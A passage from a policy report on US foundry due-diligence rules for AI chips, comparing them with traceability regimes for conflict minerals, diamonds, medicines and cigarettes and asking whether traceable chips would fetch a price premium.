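In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a product as suspect if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in most AI chips. BIS (2025) later concluded that this was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Foundries often couldn't check what a customer told them, because contracts could forbid them to examine the design file, and a design file is a poor guide to performance.

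The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 therefore relies on things that a foundry or packaging company can measure. It also covers outsourced packaging and testing companies (OSATs). A foundry with a new order applies the rule roughly as follows.

1. It looks at the manufacturing process. If the order is for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that they are controlled AI chips for data centres.
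2. It looks at the designer. The presumption falls away if the designer is "approved" or "authorised".
3. If the designer is neither, it looks at the packaging. The presumption also falls away if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can do the same.
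4. If none of this applies, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled one, which under the January 2025 rules meant a licence requirement for every destination in the world.

The limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, while a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion.

Nobody has to count the transistors. The rule uses an approximation:

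transistors in a die = transistors per square millimetre that the process can fit × area of the die

At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 300 mm² die has 27 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package have 54 billion, well above it. Counting the whole package stops a customer from evading the limit by splitting a large processor into dies that each fall below it. Because the count covers the whole package, the rule accepts it only from a company that BIS trusts to report what went into the package.

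BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom and MediaTek, and 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor. Others can apply. A committee of several US agencies considers each applicant's ownership, export record and ability to prevent diversion, and may want to visit. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country can't join either list, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

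Authorised status was meant for the many designers that BIS had not yet vetted. It was open to companies that had their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up largely of US allies, had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and agreed to let the foundry report on them.

The foundry must report each quarter the authorised designer's name, address and contact, and the product names and quantities of the controlled or presumed-controlled chips sold. The reports also include a vetting form with questions about whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or any other party appears on a US blacklist, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag. Approved designers are exempt from these reports.

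### What changed in 2026

Automatic authorised status was due to end on 13 April 2026. Six days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply for approval and the bureau more time to process applications. After that date, a designer remains authorised for only 180 days from its application. One that applies on 31 December 2026 would have until late June 2027 to get approval.

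There was also some doubt about whether the rule still worked. It depended on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman warned that foundries might conclude they no longer needed licences, although as far as he knew TSMC and others were still complying. He suggested that BIS give the requirement its own legal basis.

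BIS did so in the November 2026 rule, which also tightened the test. A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to send a controlled data-centre chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Packaging attestations no longer help designers in countries to which AI chip exports already needed a licence, or in the five countries the rule added, which include Malaysia and Singapore. National Law Review points out that the designer's location and its ultimate parent count separately. The attestation route is therefore closed both to a design firm in Penang with a German parent and to one in Munich with a Chinese parent.

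| Designer | Ways around the presumption since November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and other approved designers | Approved status |
| Independent start-up in Taiwan or Germany | Authorised status, from 2027 only for 180 days after applying for approval; packaging attestation for smaller chips |
| Start-up with its headquarters in Singapore or Malaysia | Approved status only |
| Designer in China, or with a Chinese parent | None, so the foundry needs a licence |

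Holland & Knight singles out Israel's many chip designers as likely to suffer immediately. Israel is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorised, so an Israeli designer of advanced chips needs approval, or its foundry needs a licence.

TSMC reacted within days. It is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, sources told Reuters, and will mostly limit Chinese designers to the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checked them. TSMC has not confirmed that pause, as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes, and has said publicly only that it will comply with the rules where they apply.

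The new rule affects far more than AI, because phones, televisions and cars use chips made on the 16-nanometre process, which is about ten years old. One of Nikkei Asia's sources expected delays for developers worldwide and particular harm to start-ups in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The presumption already existed, but until November a Chinese company's phone processor with 15 billion transistors could escape it if TSMC packaged the chip and attested to the transistor count. Now the foundry has to treat that processor as a data-centre chip.

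### The factory compared with the point of sale

BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a handful can make such chips, while there are many more designers and packaging companies. It expected the January 2025 rule to produce just 375 extra licence applications a year. Controlling thousands of resellers would take much more work.

Foundries also have less reason to cheat. The Sophgo wafers made up well under 1% of TSMC's revenue over the period, and TSMC earns none of the markup that a trader in Shenzhen gets for a smuggled server.

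Evidence from the factory is also hard to forge. The foundry has the design data for each product and knows how many wafers it has made. Nobody can redraw the circuits on a finished die, so investigators could match the die in Huawei's processor to Sophgo's order. A die therefore carries some evidence of its origin even if all its documents are missing. The match identifies only the company that placed the order, so investigators still have to find out whether that company was acting for someone else.

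A hidden customer can exploit this by ordering through a front company, and a real chip designer makes a good front. Designing an advanced chip takes years and a team of engineers, so a shell company with a rented office would look odd to TSMC. Sophgo was an established design firm that ordered the dies as if they were its own products, according to the House committee's chairman.

Under the current rules, Sophgo could not do this again unless TSMC got a licence, because Sophgo is Chinese. Huawei would need a designer based in a country such as Taiwan or Germany, with Chinese backers who don't appear as its owners. That company could obtain authorised status while BIS considered its application. The April amendment changed only the date, so a company that first applies in 2027 should still get 180 days of that status, which is long enough to have wafers made and delivered.

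The quarterly reports might expose the scheme, but slowly. If a foundry ships dies on 1 February, its report on them is due on 31 May, four months later. Sophgo's three million dies, spread evenly over 2023 and 2024, come to about 125,000 a month, so a front company ordering at that pace could receive half a million before the first report was due. BIS could reduce this risk by capping how many dies a new designer may order until it has approval.

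Mistakes at a foundry are therefore rarer than mistakes at a reseller, but each can be much larger. Teardowns can catch mistakes the foundry missed. Buying and opening a few of each new Chinese processor costs little compared with the value of the dies at stake, and doesn't depend on what the customer says. In the Huawei case, a teardown caught the mistake only after TSMC had made most or all of the three million dies.

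These checks do little to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips, because those chips have an approved designer and a genuine origin, and are diverted after they leave the factory.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor is of limited use without fast memory, so a company that obtains dies through a front also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Until December 2024, US controls on AI hardware concentrated on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. BIS then gave HBM its own control category, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The new limits on renting computing power through foreign data centres do not cover that category, Morrison Foerster notes. This makes sense because data centres buy HBM already built into AI chips.

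Very few companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), just as very few make leading-edge processors. But HBM is largely a standard product sold to many customers, whereas a processor die is made to one designer's plans. A teardown of a Chinese AI chip can identify who made the memory, but it can show which customer bought it only if the maker kept a record linking each stack to a sale. The memory maker's problem is therefore closer to that of a server seller, which has to find out where its goods will go after the sale.

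A buyer could also have HBM packaged with a cheap, low-end processor, export the package as an unremarkable product, and then remove the memory for use in an AI chip. A transistor count would not reveal this, because the processor really is low-end. The packaging company would be better placed to notice, since it could ask why such a basic chip needs some of the most expensive memory on the market.

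## What traceability rules did for minerals, diamonds, medicines and tobacco

Several older traceability regimes have run long enough to show how people evade the rules and how the rules affect prices. The rules on Central African minerals are the best documented, with prices for both tagged and untagged ore. Diamonds, medicines and cigarettes each add something the mineral trade lacks.

### Tagging ore in Central Africa

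Tin, tantalum and tungsten are used in solder, capacitors and cutting tools. Some of the world's supply comes from small, hand-worked mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where armed groups tax miners and traders. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies report whether any of these metals or gold in their products came from the DRC or its neighbours.

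The duty falls on companies that file reports with the SEC. They ask their suppliers about the metal's origin and must investigate further if the answers suggest it came from the region. They must disclose what they find but may keep buying the metal. Enforcement has been light. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* notes that relief for some of these provisions is still in effect.

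ITSCI (formerly iTSCi), a private scheme that the tin industry set up around 2010, does the physical tracing. Government mining agents seal each bag of ore from an approved mine with a numbered tag and record it in a logbook. Many smelters and traders rely on these tags, according to Argus' *Minerals monitor ITSCI withdraws from Walikale in DRC* (2025). To pass off ore from a forbidden mine as approved, a smuggler needs a tag, an official willing to make a false entry, and an approved mine that could plausibly have produced that much ore.

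Traders told experts reporting to the United Nations (2017) that black-market tags, used to pass ore off as coming from approved mines, cost about $3 for a 50 kg bag. At $4 per kg, a 2013 price at South Kivu's tin mines, the bag would be worth $200, so the tag would add 1.5% to its cost. In one district, a church that claimed to own an unapproved mine had the mine's ore tagged as coming from approved ones. Some of the mining agents and police there belonged to the church.

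One fraud did show up in the logbooks. Recorded output at approved sites around Bisie, an unapproved tin mine, rose sharply from November 2016, then dropped to zero at two of the sites in March 2017, when an investigation began. The UN experts concluded that the ore had probably come from Bisie. Comparing quantities revealed the fraud that the tags had concealed, but only after months of shipments.

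Smuggling depended on personal networks as well as corrupt officials. In *Regulating the old game of smuggling?*, Wakenge, Dijkzeul and Vlassenroot (2018) followed smugglers through northern Katanga and found that they relied on miners and middlemen they already knew and trusted. The miners and middlemen also used these networks to cheat the smugglers.

### What a tag was worth

Peter Harrell, a US State Department official quoted in Mining Weekly's *Tin miners getting twice the price for certified DRC ore*, gives the most direct price comparison. Experts reporting to the United Nations (2014) recorded tin prices on the way to Rwanda, where all ore carried tags. Experts reporting to the United Nations (2015) compared prices for coltan, the ore of tantalum.

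| Date | Comparison | Prices | What differed besides the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tin ore in South Kivu | $2 per kg uncertified, $4 certified | Possibly the mine and the grade of ore |
| October 2013 | Tin on the way to Rwanda | $4 per kg at the mine, $8 in the city of Bukavu, $15 in Rwanda | Transport, taxes and traders' margins |
| 2014 | Coltan at Rubaya and in Rwanda | About 20% more in Rwanda | Rubaya had a single lawful buyer, which sometimes paid late |

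Refined tin cost about $23 per kg in London in October 2013, so a kilogram of ore that was two-thirds tin held about $15 of metal, which matches the price the UN experts found for tagged ore in Rwanda. If their figure was for ore of that grade, tagged ore sold for roughly the value of its metal. In that case, the price gap between tagged and untagged ore was mainly a discount on untagged ore, which had lost many of its buyers, rather than a premium for the tag.

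Mining companies also treated the tag as a condition of selling ore. When the DRC's biggest coltan miner left ITSCI in 2019 because of rising costs, others that had complained about the fees stayed because they feared they couldn't sell untagged ore, according to Engineering News' *Congolese mining company leaves ITSCI certification scheme over cost*.

In Harrell's example the miners received the extra $2, but on the route to Rwanda they received only $4 of the final $15 price. The largest increase, $7, came at the border just outside Bukavu, and traders and smugglers shared it with whoever let them through. Near Goma, further north, smugglers paid Congolese and Rwandan soldiers in cash. Tagging all the ore on one side of a border and little on the other had created a reason to smuggle.

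Buyers paid something closer to a real premium in 2025, when fighting made tagged Congolese ore scarce. Western smelters avoided the DRC and Rwanda and paid much higher prices for ore from Burundi, Mozambique and Ethiopia, an analyst says in Creamer Media's *Prices of aerospace material tantalite hit two-year highs on Congo unrest*. Suppliers in those countries presumably received the premium, although some of the increase reflected their limited supply. Other buyers did not do the same. Almost all the tantalum sold on the spot market in Africa's Great Lakes region that year went to China, according to MMTA's *Rubaya and the tantalum market*.

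### What happened to the miners

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, published its last required assessment of the SEC rule in October 2024. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) compares violence from 2004 to 2022 in the Congolese territories most affected by the rule with violence in other territories. It finds no evidence that the rule reduced violence in the eastern DRC.

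Violence also spread around small gold mines. GAO links the rule to a 43% to 95% rise in the monthly likelihood of a violent event in the average affected territory with gold mines. Gold is valuable and easy to carry and melt down, so armed groups had reason to fight over it once buyers began asking where the other three metals came from.

In a 2023 study cited by GAO, Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers fell by 42% to 51% at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited. Bloem suggests that men without mining income had more reason to join armed groups. The Congolese president had also banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the American law caused.

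The results around tagged mines were better. Bok Baik and colleagues, also cited by GAO, found that after companies began filing reports in 2014, conflict became less likely near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but more likely near gold mines. Households in tagged areas reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, but they did not feel safer. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and experts told GAO they would never have expected a disclosure rule alone to bring peace to the region.

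Investors also learned little from the reports. In 2023, 1,017 companies filed them, and GAO estimates that 62% of those that investigated their supply chains still couldn't determine whether the minerals came from the region.

### Smuggling since 2024

In April 2024 M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda's army, captured the mines at Rubaya, which produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23 collected at least $800,000 a month in taxes on coltan there, according to Kitco's *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025). It doubled the diggers' wages to keep them at work and used forced labour to widen the roads for trucks. ITSCI has suspended its activities in large parts of North and South Kivu, including the district around Rubaya.

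Smuggled coltan is now tagged in Rwanda, according to Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026). Four traders told the campaign group that smuggled Rubaya coltan they sold to Rwandan exporters was given ITSCI tags. Another smuggler claimed that a phone call to the Rwandan mining authorities was enough to get as many tags as necessary. Rwanda's official coltan exports grew more than 2.5-fold between 2021 and 2025. Global Witness believes some of the smuggled coltan may have ended up in products from Apple, Toyota and Nvidia.

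ITSCI points out that it has suspended exporters. It also questions a UN estimate that smugglers took 120 tonnes a month into Rwanda from May 2024, because the tantalum ore it tagged increased by only 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high in 2023, so the increase understates the total amount smuggled. In *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*, a Rwandan government spokeswoman describes the country's mining sector as regulated and formalised.

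Exporters can also change schemes. ITSCI suspended the exporter Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and the company began working with a rival scheme, Better Mining, that same month. Better Mining denies that conflict ore has entered its system. If chip sellers or data centres can choose among private auditors, they too could switch after a suspension.

A laboratory can estimate where ore came from by analysing its chemistry, using a technique that Germany spent millions of dollars developing. An expert interviewed by Global Witness said that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply the technique and questions its reliability. Even a good test does little for a traceability scheme if the government that controls the samples won't allow it.

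### Rough diamonds

The Kimberley Process, which began in January 2003, relies on governments instead of private tags. Its members may trade rough diamonds only with each other. The exporting government seals each parcel and issues a numbered certificate, and customs officers in the importing country check both. Forging a certificate is risky because the two governments can compare records. Large discrepancies may also show up in the trade statistics they publish.

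The weak point comes before the first certificate is issued. A smuggler can carry stones across a border in a pocket and sell them to a dealer, who presents them as locally mined. The government there then issues a genuine certificate with a false origin. Traders also mix stones from several countries, and the certificate may then give the origin only as "mixed".

Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from almost nothing in the late 1990s to more than $100 million a year by the mid-2000s, so the Kimberley Process probably helped bring trade into the open. Its effect on war is harder to judge, because the civil wars in Sierra Leone and Angola both ended in 2002, before it started. Smuggling from the Central African Republic continued after the Kimberley Process suspended the country's exports in 2013.

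The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds narrowly, as stones that finance rebels against a legitimate government. The definition therefore left out the violence by Zimbabwe's own army at the Marange diamond fields in 2008. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a wider definition.

A certificate does not obviously raise the price of diamonds, because every lawful parcel has one. The holder of an uncertified stone has to sell to someone who can obtain a certificate, and that buyer can demand a discount. The rule therefore lowers the price of uncertified stones, as tagging rules do for untagged ore.

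### Prescription medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each package of a prescription medicine to carry its own serial number, printed in a barcode with the product code, batch and expiry date. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies may deal only with licensed or registered firms. They must exchange electronic records at each sale, and must isolate and investigate any suspicious package. There is no central database, so each company keeps its own records and must answer when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks about a package.

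A counterfeiter can print a plausible serial number on a box of medicine, but a pharmacist can check it with the manufacturer, and the same number on many boxes is a sign of copying. When counterfeit Ozempic, a diabetes drug, got into the lawful US supply chain in 2023, the FDA published the batch and serial number on the counterfeit boxes so that pharmacies could look for them.

A package with a correct number can still have the wrong contents. In January 2022 the drug maker Gilead said that over two years distributors had sold more than 85,000 bottles of its HIV medicines with forged histories, worth about $250 million. Some were genuine bottles refilled with other pills. The Super Micro defendants allegedly did something similar by putting real-looking labels on dummy servers.

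The scheme also took more than a decade to build, even in a country with licensed sellers and a strong regulator. The law set a November 2023 deadline for tracing individual packages electronically, but the FDA extended it in stages, to November 2026 for the smallest pharmacies.

Pharmacies have no reason to pay extra for a traceable package, because they cannot legally buy any other kind. The whole trade bears the costs of scanners, software and staff time. Buyers of stolen or counterfeit medicine expect a lower price, and an unusually cheap offer is one warning sign for pharmacists.

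### Cigarettes

Cigarette smuggling is the closest parallel to chip diversion, because much of it once involved genuine goods from well-known manufacturers. In the 1990s, large quantities of cigarettes left the factory untaxed, supposedly for export, and were brought back and sold without duty. In 2004, Philip Morris settled a dispute with the European Union over this trade, agreeing to pay about $1 billion over 12 years and to control its distributors more closely.

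A protocol to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2018, requires its parties to track cigarettes and forbids them to delegate that duty to the tobacco industry. Under the EU's system, which started in May 2019, every packet carries a unique code from an issuer independent of the manufacturer. Manufacturers and wholesalers scan the goods at each step until the goods leave for the shop, and independent companies store the data. Inspectors can scan a seized packet to find its intended market and the last firm that recorded handling it.

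A manufacturer therefore can't quietly invent codes or rewrite a packet's history. A counterfeiter can copy a valid code, but the copy will point to the wrong place or turn up twice. The system is weakest against cigarettes that never enter it, such as those from secret factories and cheap brands made abroad for smuggling. These make up much of what smugglers sell in Europe today. Smuggling of the big companies' own brands began to decline well before 2019, so the codes can't account for most of the decline.

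Britain also requires tobacco companies not to supply a market with so much that the surplus is likely to be smuggled back into Britain. In 2014 the tax authority fined British American Tobacco £650,000 for oversupplying hand-rolling tobacco to Belgium. The authority could act on the mismatch between shipments and likely demand, just as a chip seller doing due diligence can question an order too large for the buyer's building.

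The codes don't make lawful cigarettes more valuable to smokers. Tax accounts for most of the retail price in much of Europe, so a smuggler who avoids it can charge far less than a shop and still make a profit.

### How chips differ

A bag of ore has no built-in identity, so anyone who obtains a tag can pass the bag off as another, and even a chemical test links the ore only to a deposit. A chip has a secret key and can sign a challenge, so a corrupt official can't sell its identity the way one could sell a mineral tag for $3. A running chip can also help show where it is. Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check location, and timing a chip's replies is the only one they consider both highly effective and non-invasive. But a registry's entries on ownership and use would still depend on people, and someone could buy a false entry as easily as a tag.

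The mineral and chip supply chains also narrow to a few companies at different stages. A Congolese official told GAO that the country had 4,000 to 5,000 mines producing the four minerals, many in remote areas with armed groups nearby. Ore reaches a small number of companies only at the smelter, after traders have mixed it and any false tags have been attached. Most AI chips pass through a small number of companies at the start, before anyone has a motive to falsify the record, and become harder to trace later, among resellers and data centres.

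The mineral, diamond and medicine rules are meant to keep bad goods away from all buyers, and many buyers want the rules to work. A pharmacist who scans a package, for example, doesn't want to sell fake pills. Chip controls are meant to stop certain buyers from getting products that have nothing wrong with them. A company in Shenzhen that buys a smuggled server already knows where it came from and doesn't want to report it. Cigarettes fall in between, because a smoker may knowingly buy a smuggled packet.

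Smuggled AI servers also differ in price. They sell for more than the same machine costs in the United States, whereas untagged ore, uncertified diamonds and untaxed cigarettes sell for less than their lawful equivalents. An ore smuggler therefore needs false papers that travel with the ore and get it into the lawful market, while a chip smuggler taking a server out of that market needs papers showing it is still in its rack in Malaysia. As a result, mineral inspectors look for minerals with the wrong records, but chip inspectors mainly have to look for recorded servers that are missing.

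## Whether traceable chips can command a higher price

If lawful buyers paid more for AI chips with a proven history, the extra money would cover part of the cost of tracing. If they paid enough, owners would also have a commercial reason not to sell to smugglers. Some buyers pay high prices for servers in Shenzhen because they can't lawfully get the hardware, and they care little about its papers, so those prices aren't evidence that lawful buyers would pay more for a proven history.

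### Three price gaps

Three price differences are easy to confuse. A traceability premium is the extra amount a lawful buyer pays for a chip with a proven history, compared with an identical chip without one. A discount for doubtful papers is the amount a lawful buyer takes off the ordinary price because a chip's records have gaps or look false. A scarcity markup is the extra amount a buyer who can't lawfully get a chip pays for a smuggled one.

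The table applies all three to a server with eight B300 chips. The $630,000 and $450,000 prices are invented, and the other two are in line with reports from late November 2026.

| Server | Buyer | Price | Compared with the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices and warranty | Lawful | $600,000 | – |
| Full history that the buyer can verify | Lawful | $630,000 | 5% premium |
| Missing or doubtful papers | Lawful | $450,000 | 25% discount |
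| Smuggled | Shut out of the lawful market | $3,000,000 | 400% markup |

Of the $180,000 gap between the $630,000 and $450,000 prices, only $30,000 is a premium for better records. The other $150,000 is a discount on servers that lawful buyers distrust, much like the gap between tagged and untagged ore in the Congo. A company selling tracing services could cite those two prices alone and call the whole 40% difference a premium. The scarcity markup gives owners a reason to avoid tracing, because they can collect it only by taking the server out of the lawful market.

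The argument that a premium could reduce smuggling depends on five claims:

1. Lawful buyers value a proven history.
2. They can tell traced chips from untraced ones.
3. Traced and untraced chips compete for the same buyers.
4. The premium exceeds the cost of tracing, and competition doesn't remove it.
5. The premium is large enough to keep chips out of the grey market.

If only the first four were true, tracing would be a good business but would leave smuggling much as it is.

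### Legal safety and warranty

The best reason for a lawful buyer to care about a chip's past is legal risk. US controls follow the hardware, so even a foreign data centre that only houses a tenant's servers may be liable for what is in them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025). The rules also forbid anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service an item that they know was exported illegally.

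But the buyer may not need a complete history to be safe, because liability under that ban depends on knowledge. A buyer with a genuine invoice from a known seller and no red flags is already fairly well protected. A longer record adds some protection and may also reveal a problem the buyer would otherwise have missed in good faith.

A warranty is easier to value. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, and Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a hardware vendor's guide, warns that chips from informal sellers often come with little or no warranty. It advises buyers to ask for the original invoices. A warranty's value depends on how often chips fail. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) gives a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on Meta's report on training Llama 3. At that rate, if a replacement chip costs $50,000, replacements for an eight-chip server would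 cost about $36,000 a year, or 6% of a $600,000 price. At the 0.45% replacement rate of the American research centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, they would cost $1,800.

Even the higher figure supports good invoices rather than full traceability. A manufacturer needs to know when it sold the chip, through which channel, and whether the warranty passes to a new owner, but not every warehouse in between. Buyers also can't always tell how much cover they are getting because, according to IntuitionLabs, Nvidia publishes no fixed warranty period for its data-centre chips.

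### What lenders and insurers ask for

Many neoclouds borrow to buy chips and pledge the chips as collateral. If the borrower fails, the lender has to sell the chips or rent them out, and both are harder if the chips' legal status is in doubt. Lenders should therefore be among the first to reward chips with a proven history.

The best-known loan backed by GPUs shows that a company can borrow a great deal against lawful chips, but not that the chips' records lower the interest rate. In March 2026 the American cloud company CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion facility, which Latham & Watkins (2026) describe as the first investment-grade financing backed by GPUs. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) puts the interest on the floating-rate part at 2.25 percentage points above a standard US benchmark. The lenders relied heavily on Meta's contracted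 payments, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*.

Cheaper credit could make a server with a documented history worth more to a buyer. Suppose the documents cut the interest rate by two percentage points on a $480,000 loan for a $600,000 server, and the borrower repaid the loan evenly over four years. The average balance would be about $240,000, so the borrower would save about $19,200, or 3.2% of the server's price. A buyer might pay up to that much extra for the documents.

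Since the US rule of November 2026, lenders have asked many more questions about export controls. Most of the questions are about licences and tenants:

- Citigroup, ING, Natixis and UOB asked Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, whether chips could legally be shipped to and used in Indonesia. Zankore had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but had not drawn on it, as The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* reports.
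- Bankers froze work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would use in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*.
- GMI Cloud, which wants $300 million for chips in Thailand, may have to repay everything early if the United States blacklists its customer Tencent. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* describes this proposed term.
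- Citi and JPMorgan added wording on export controls to a proposed $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres. It could let them call a default after a violation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg.

Under none of these reported terms does a borrower benefit from documenting its chips' chain of custody. GMI Cloud could prove where every chip had been since it left the factory and still have to repay its loan because of Tencent. The lenders' conditions also mostly affect whether a company can borrow, not its interest rate. A lawyer at Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may want to see a US licence before they release money for chips.

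For a company that can't buy a server without a loan, being able to borrow can be worth far more than 3% of the server's price. A clean list of tenants can be worth that much too. DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, told its banks that it was ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg's sources said DayOne's multibillion-dollar share sale could go ahead in 2027 only if the company cut every link with Megaspeed. But this value belongs to the company, depends on its conduct, and doesn't pass to the next owner when a chip is sold.

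Banks may eventually ask for more detailed records. They are already pressing clients to show who uses their chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*, and the Singaporean bank DBS includes a warranty of legal compliance in its standard terms. A chip registry would make that warranty easier to check. The warning signs for financial institutions in Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* are still about customers, such as a newly formed company or a payment from someone who isn't the declared user.

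Insurance is at an earlier stage. Nvidia has discussed cover that would pay lenders if a neocloud defaulted and its chips sold for too little to repay the loan. Realtid's *Nvidia vill skjuta över AI-risken på försäkringsbolagen*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the talks may not lead to an agreement and that Nvidia has given at least one insurer data on how fast its chips lose value. An insurer would have good reason to exclude chips that nobody can lawfully resell, but no published terms are known to exclude them, and no discount is known for chips with a proven history.

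Insurers first have to price a larger uncertainty, which is how much value the chips will lose. A research firm estimates that an eight-chip H100 system is worth about $320,000, close to its original price, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达与保险公司讨论AI芯片贷款保险 转移风险支撑5000亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese article on the same talks. If the supply of computing power caught up with demand, the system could lose a third of its value within a year and be worth about $30,000 after six years. Losing more than $100,000 in a year would matter much more to a lender than a price premium of a few per cent for traceable chips.

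### Prices of used chips

A premium for traceable chips should be easiest to see in the second-hand market, because used chips of the same model have different histories. A fair test would compare completed sales of chips with and without full records, all of the same model, age and condition and sold in the same month. No such comparison has been found.

Most published figures are asking prices. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) found that these vary too much by sales channel, condition and type of card to establish a general discount for used chips. Introl's *सेकेंडरी GPU मार्केट*, the Hindi edition of its guide, puts chips from eBay and other informal sellers 20% to 40% below the normal price. Part of that discount probably reflects doubtful origins, but buyers also face missing warranties, misdescribed goods and counterfeits. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone pays more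 than the normal price for a chip from a good source.

*Compramos equipos informáticos usados*, a page by the reseller EXIT Technologies, describes complete H100 servers with known health and a documented configuration as a different market from mixed lots with "weak provenance". The account is plausible and comes from a company that trades in such goods, but it gives no prices.

The most specific figure, though also the least reliable, comes from a valuation report by SiliconX (2026), a company that documents used hardware. The report values 24 H100s, each with a digital "passport" recording its chain of custody, at $590,400, which is 28% more than SiliconX estimates an ordinary disposal firm would pay. But the named seller is "Acme Infrastructure", a traditional placeholder name, so the report is probably a demonstration. Even if the sale were real, the 28% would also reflect tests of each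 chip's condition and a better sales channel.

The November rule could have provided a natural experiment, because it put an unusual number of chips on the market at once. Sellers have discussed deals for thousands of B300s since the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, which summarises a CNBC report. Two of CNBC's sources thought the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. A Goldman Sachs note quoted by Freedom Bunker describes the chips as already deployed, whereas the CNBC summary doesn't say whether they are new or used. Neither gives sale prices, so they can't show whether better records raised prices.

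B300 rents outside China fell in November. The head of Liquid Compute blamed Asian operators that had lost Chinese customers and were offering the capacity to Americans, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Many of those operators presumably had valid invoices for their chips, which suggests, though only indirectly, that proof of origin does not protect operators from a glut.

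### Hidden defects and the market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. His example was used cars, some good and some "lemons" with hidden faults. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further.

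The same could happen with used servers. Suppose half of those for sale have clean histories and are worth $500,000 each to a lawful buyer, while the other half have doubtful histories and are worth $300,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $400,000. If the owners of clean servers can earn $450,000 by keeping them, they won't sell. Buyers then realise that only doubtful servers are left and offer $300,000.

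A reliable record would let clean servers sell for $500,000 again, 25% more than the average price buyers first offered. Doubtful servers would sell for 25% less than that average. The record would also allow sales that would not otherwise happen, and these are a better argument for a registry than the premium alone.

A buyer can use attestation to identify the chip on offer, but not to find out where it has been. Until there is a registry that buyers can consult, they have to rely on the seller's invoices, which can be forged.

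Akerlof's argument also applies only if the hidden quality matters to the buyer. For a working chip, the hidden quality that matters most is often its condition. McNulty argues that the value of a large group of GPUs depends on how well it is running and whether the staff who understand it are still there, and that lenders can see neither. Provenance doesn't show condition, since a chip with a perfect chain of custody may have run hot for four years and a smuggled one may be unused. A health report is a separate product, and a buyer with a limited budget might prefer it to proof of provenance.

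### Separate groups of buyers

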